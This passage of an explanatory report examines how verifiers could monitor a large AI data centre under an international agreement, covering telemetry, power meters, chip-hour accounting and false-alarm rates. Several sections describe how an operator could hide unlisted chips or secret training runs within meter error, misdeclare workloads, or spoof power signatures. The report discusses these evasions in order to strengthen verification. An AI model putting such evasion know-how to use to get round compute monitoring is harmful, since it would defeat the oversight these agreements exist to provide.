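Inspectors would also need access to places without instruments. Baker and colleagues want them to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and to compare the metered power with the cooling equipment on site. Following nuclear practice, they would also have inspectors check a data center's design during construction, looking for hidden rooms.

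Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras and four include off-chip devices. A 2025 report by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes all three, as well as surprise inspections and power monitoring. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

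### Devices that nobody has finished

Ordinary meters, probes and cameras are on sale, but several parts of the scheme are not:

- Baker and colleagues list the sensors themselves as open work, because somebody has to design suitable ones or show that existing models can withstand a hostile state.
- Tamper-proof server enclosures would stop an operator from reaching the chips, whereas a tamper-evident seal only reveals that it did. Nobody has built one to the required standard.
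- The trusted cluster for re-running declared work does not exist yet. If it had 1 percent of the site's capacity, its 500 H100s alone would cost $15 million, about ten times the high estimate for the verifier's devices.
- No GPU on sale is known to sign its telemetry.
- A secure processor beside each AI chip could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

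Scher and Thiergart consider another measure especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry an inference service's text inputs and outputs but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. This site would have 391 groups, and a hidden run on 5,000 chips would be impractically slow because it would have to span 40 of them. The restriction would suit only a site that has given up large training runs.

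### From readings to a daily report

The server software reads nine counters on each of the 50,000 chips once a second, which makes 450,000 readings a second, or 38.9 billion a day. At four bytes each, they take up about 156 gigabytes. The row and cooling meters add 2,160 readings a second, less than a gigabyte a day. The 44 probes each take 38,000 readings a second and together produce about 290 gigabytes a day, nearly twice as much as the telemetry from all the chips.

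A computer on the site would turn these readings into a report in four steps:

1. It checks the signatures and times, and records any gaps.
2. It classifies each chip's telemetry in 30-second windows, which gives 144 million labels a day, such as "training" or "not training".
3. It adds the labels up into GPU-hours. The site has 1.2 million GPU-hours a day in total.
4. It writes the report: the serial numbers of the chips that proved their identity, the site's energy use, and GPU-hours by type of work. At 100 bytes per chip, the list would take up about five megabytes.

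Small labeling errors add up to large ones in the third step. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, so a site that used it and ran only inference would report about 37,000 GPU-hours of training a day. At the 20 percent utilization NVIDIA measured on its own clusters, those hours would reach the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in about a year. The software could subtract the expected errors, but the right amount to subtract depends on the type of work, which the labels are meant to identify.

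Sending a daily report also conflicts with the precautions that make the sensors acceptable to the operator. Baker and colleagues want the devices disconnected from the internet in many cases, with inspectors reading the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. One compromise would be a one-way link that carries only the five-megabyte report, in a format the operator can read. The operator could still block the link, so the agreement would have to treat a missing report as a reason for inspectors to visit.

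### Accounting for chip-hours

The totals become useful when the verifier compares them with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The simplest counts the hours during which chips were active and converts the declared work into hours:

$$\text{hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{best plausible utilization}}$$

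Suppose the operator declares a training run of $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations in a month. An H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour. If the verifier assumes a well-run job reaches 50 percent of the peak, the run accounts for 22.5 million GPU-hours. If the operator was honest but reached only 40 percent, its chips were active for 28.1 million GPU-hours. The 5.6 million GPU-hours left unexplained would be enough for a secret run of $10^{25}$ operations at 50 percent utilization.

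Assuming a lower utilization would clear the honest operator, but it would also let a cheat with more efficient software hide work. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating more closely what the declared job could achieve, or helping the operator reach the assumed efficiency.

Another method estimates operations from power. Some training software repeats calculations to save memory, so the chip performs more operations than the declaration lists, and the method has to allow for this. Even then, Kimpson and colleagues found that it gives only an upper limit on hidden work.

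Mixed hardware adds a loophole. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in an hour, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. If the operator gives each server the job it does best but declares the opposite assignment, the declaration accounts for every hour but only half the work. Baker and colleagues would close this loophole by accepting only declarations that assign jobs efficiently.

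The remaining method compares each chip's power signature with the one expected from the declared work, as the signature check on a GPU's power cable does. An operator might defeat it by completing a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the signature the same. Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is feasible.

### Comparing signals with each other

Comparing signed chip identities with rack power provides a limited check on both. Four H100 servers draw about 7.4 kilowatts when idle and 33.9 if each runs at the highest draw measured at Brookhaven. If 32 chips sign as being in a rack that draws only 3 kilowatts, some of them are probably elsewhere. If the rack draws 40 kilowatts, it contains equipment that isn't on the list. Most readings will fall between these limits, where a fifth server could go undetected, since five servers at moderate load draw about 31 kilowatts.

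The verifier could learn more by giving a randomly chosen rack a task. It would send the rack's 32 chips calculations to run in an on-off pattern chosen on the spot, and check both the answers and the rack's power meter. The meter reading should swing between about 7 and 34 kilowatts in step with the pattern. If the chips were in another building, the answers might arrive but the reading would not change. Testing each rack for five minutes a day would use 0.35 percent of the site's computing time. The verifier would have to test a few racks at a time, because starting all 6,250 servers at once would raise the site's load by about 41 megawatts.

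The row and cooling meters can also check the site's energy balance. Suppose that in one hour the grid supplies 60 megawatts, the generators 13 and the batteries 2, a total of 75. The rows use 58 and the cooling and building 14, and the verifier expects to lose 3 in transformers and wiring. The two sides match, but each has an error:

| Source of error | Assumed size | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Supply meters | 0.5% of 75 MW | 0.4 |
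| Row and cooling meters | 1% of 72 MW | 0.7 |
| Estimated losses | a fifth of 3 MW | 0.6 |
| Sum, if all three go the same way | | 1.7 |

Those 1.7 megawatts could power about 1,600 H100s at the highest measured draw, roughly 3 percent of the site and twice the threshold in the US export rule. Meter errors stay fairly constant from month to month, so the verifier would notice the addition of 1,600 chips more easily than 1,600 present since the first day.

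Baker and colleagues warn that small violations in different places can add up. An operator could run 1,600 unlisted chips and hide work among the 50,000 listed ones, with each violation too small to stand out.

### False alarms at one site and at hundreds

The day-long version of the site-level tracker has at most a 0.1 percent chance of flagging an honest site. If verifiers started a new test every day at each of the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, they would get between one false alarm every three days and 1.3 a day, which inspectors could probably follow up.

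Running one endless test at each site would produce even fewer false alarms, because the 0.1 percent limit holds however long the test lasts. But honest observations shrink the running product on which the test relies. By the formula that Kimpson and colleagues use, a typical honest day shrinks it by a factor of about $10^{24}$, so an undisguised training run that began the next day would take about an hour and a half to raise an alarm instead of ten minutes. After an honest month, it would take about 39 hours. Restarting the test daily avoids this delay but produces more false alarms.

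The estimate of one false alarm every three days to 1.3 a day will not carry over directly to real sites. It comes from simulated inference, and many of the data centers in the count probably hold no AI chips. Real false alarms would also cluster at certain sites, since a site whose honest work has a regular rhythm might trigger the test every day while others never would. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold from each facility's own power record during periods without training, but somebody first has to confirm that no training took place.

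The chips' own power controllers, which produced a misleading rhythm on a single A100, should matter less at this scale. Controllers on separate chips are out of step, so their combined signal grows with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from a synchronized training run grows in proportion to the number of chips. With 50,000 chips, the controllers' signal is about 220 times weaker relative to the training signal than it is on one chip.

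False alarms would be far more frequent at the chip level. In Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one GPU. At that rate, probes on all 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 alarms an hour, while the 44 probes would produce five.

One alarm is too little evidence to estimate a rate, since it is statistically compatible with anything from about 140 to 32,000 alarms an hour across the site. The test GPU was also idle for most of the test, and a software update at a real site could set off every probe at once.

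Requiring two signals to agree would remove some false alarms, but fewer than multiplying their false-alarm rates suggests, since a regular batch job could trigger both the tracker and the probe. For the alarms that remain, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier first ask for clarification. It could then investigate the specific equipment, demand closer monitoring of it, call for a temporary pause of the cluster, or impose a partial penalty.

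### The declaration, line by line

Signed identities give the most complete answers, although the verifier would need its own software to check the H100's signatures. Power readings are good evidence that chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which the operator powers down any hardware whose use the verifier can't confirm, and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off. An outlet meter that reads zero is well suited to that check if inspectors have ruled out a second power cable.

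The report line on use will need human input for some time. A classifier can label a workload as training but can't identify the model or show that the operator had permission to train it. Some uses are easier to confirm. For example, anyone can check the results of cryptocurrency mining in moments without repeating the work.

The table shows how the example site could fill in each line. "Automatic" assumes that the seals and signatures hold.

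| Line | How it is filled | Error, or what a person must add |
|---|---|---|
| Site and location | Statement and inspection | Timed replies from the chips confirm only the region |
| Operator, chip owner and tenants | Statement | Contracts and customer records |
| Models and serial numbers of reporting chips | Automatic, daily | Some chips will be missing because of repairs |
| Chips that do not report | Inspection | Up to about 1,600 running H100s fit within the meters' error; chips without power leave no trace |
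| Power capacity | Statement | Meters give only the highest load so far |
| Electricity used | Automatic | About 0.5%, if every source has a meter |
| Active chip-hours | With a stated error | Light work can resemble idling; outlet readings come from the operator |
| Operations performed | With a stated error, as an upper limit | Number format, clock speed and re-runs of sampled work |
| Training or inference | With a stated error | About 3% of other work labeled as training in tests; more errors if the operator disguises it |
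| Model, data and code | Statement | Re-runs on a trusted cluster, which does not exist yet |
| Chips declared as off | Automatic | Inspection for second power cables and to confirm that the chips are still there |
| Arrivals and removals | Automatic for reporting chips, within a day | Reason, buyer and destination |
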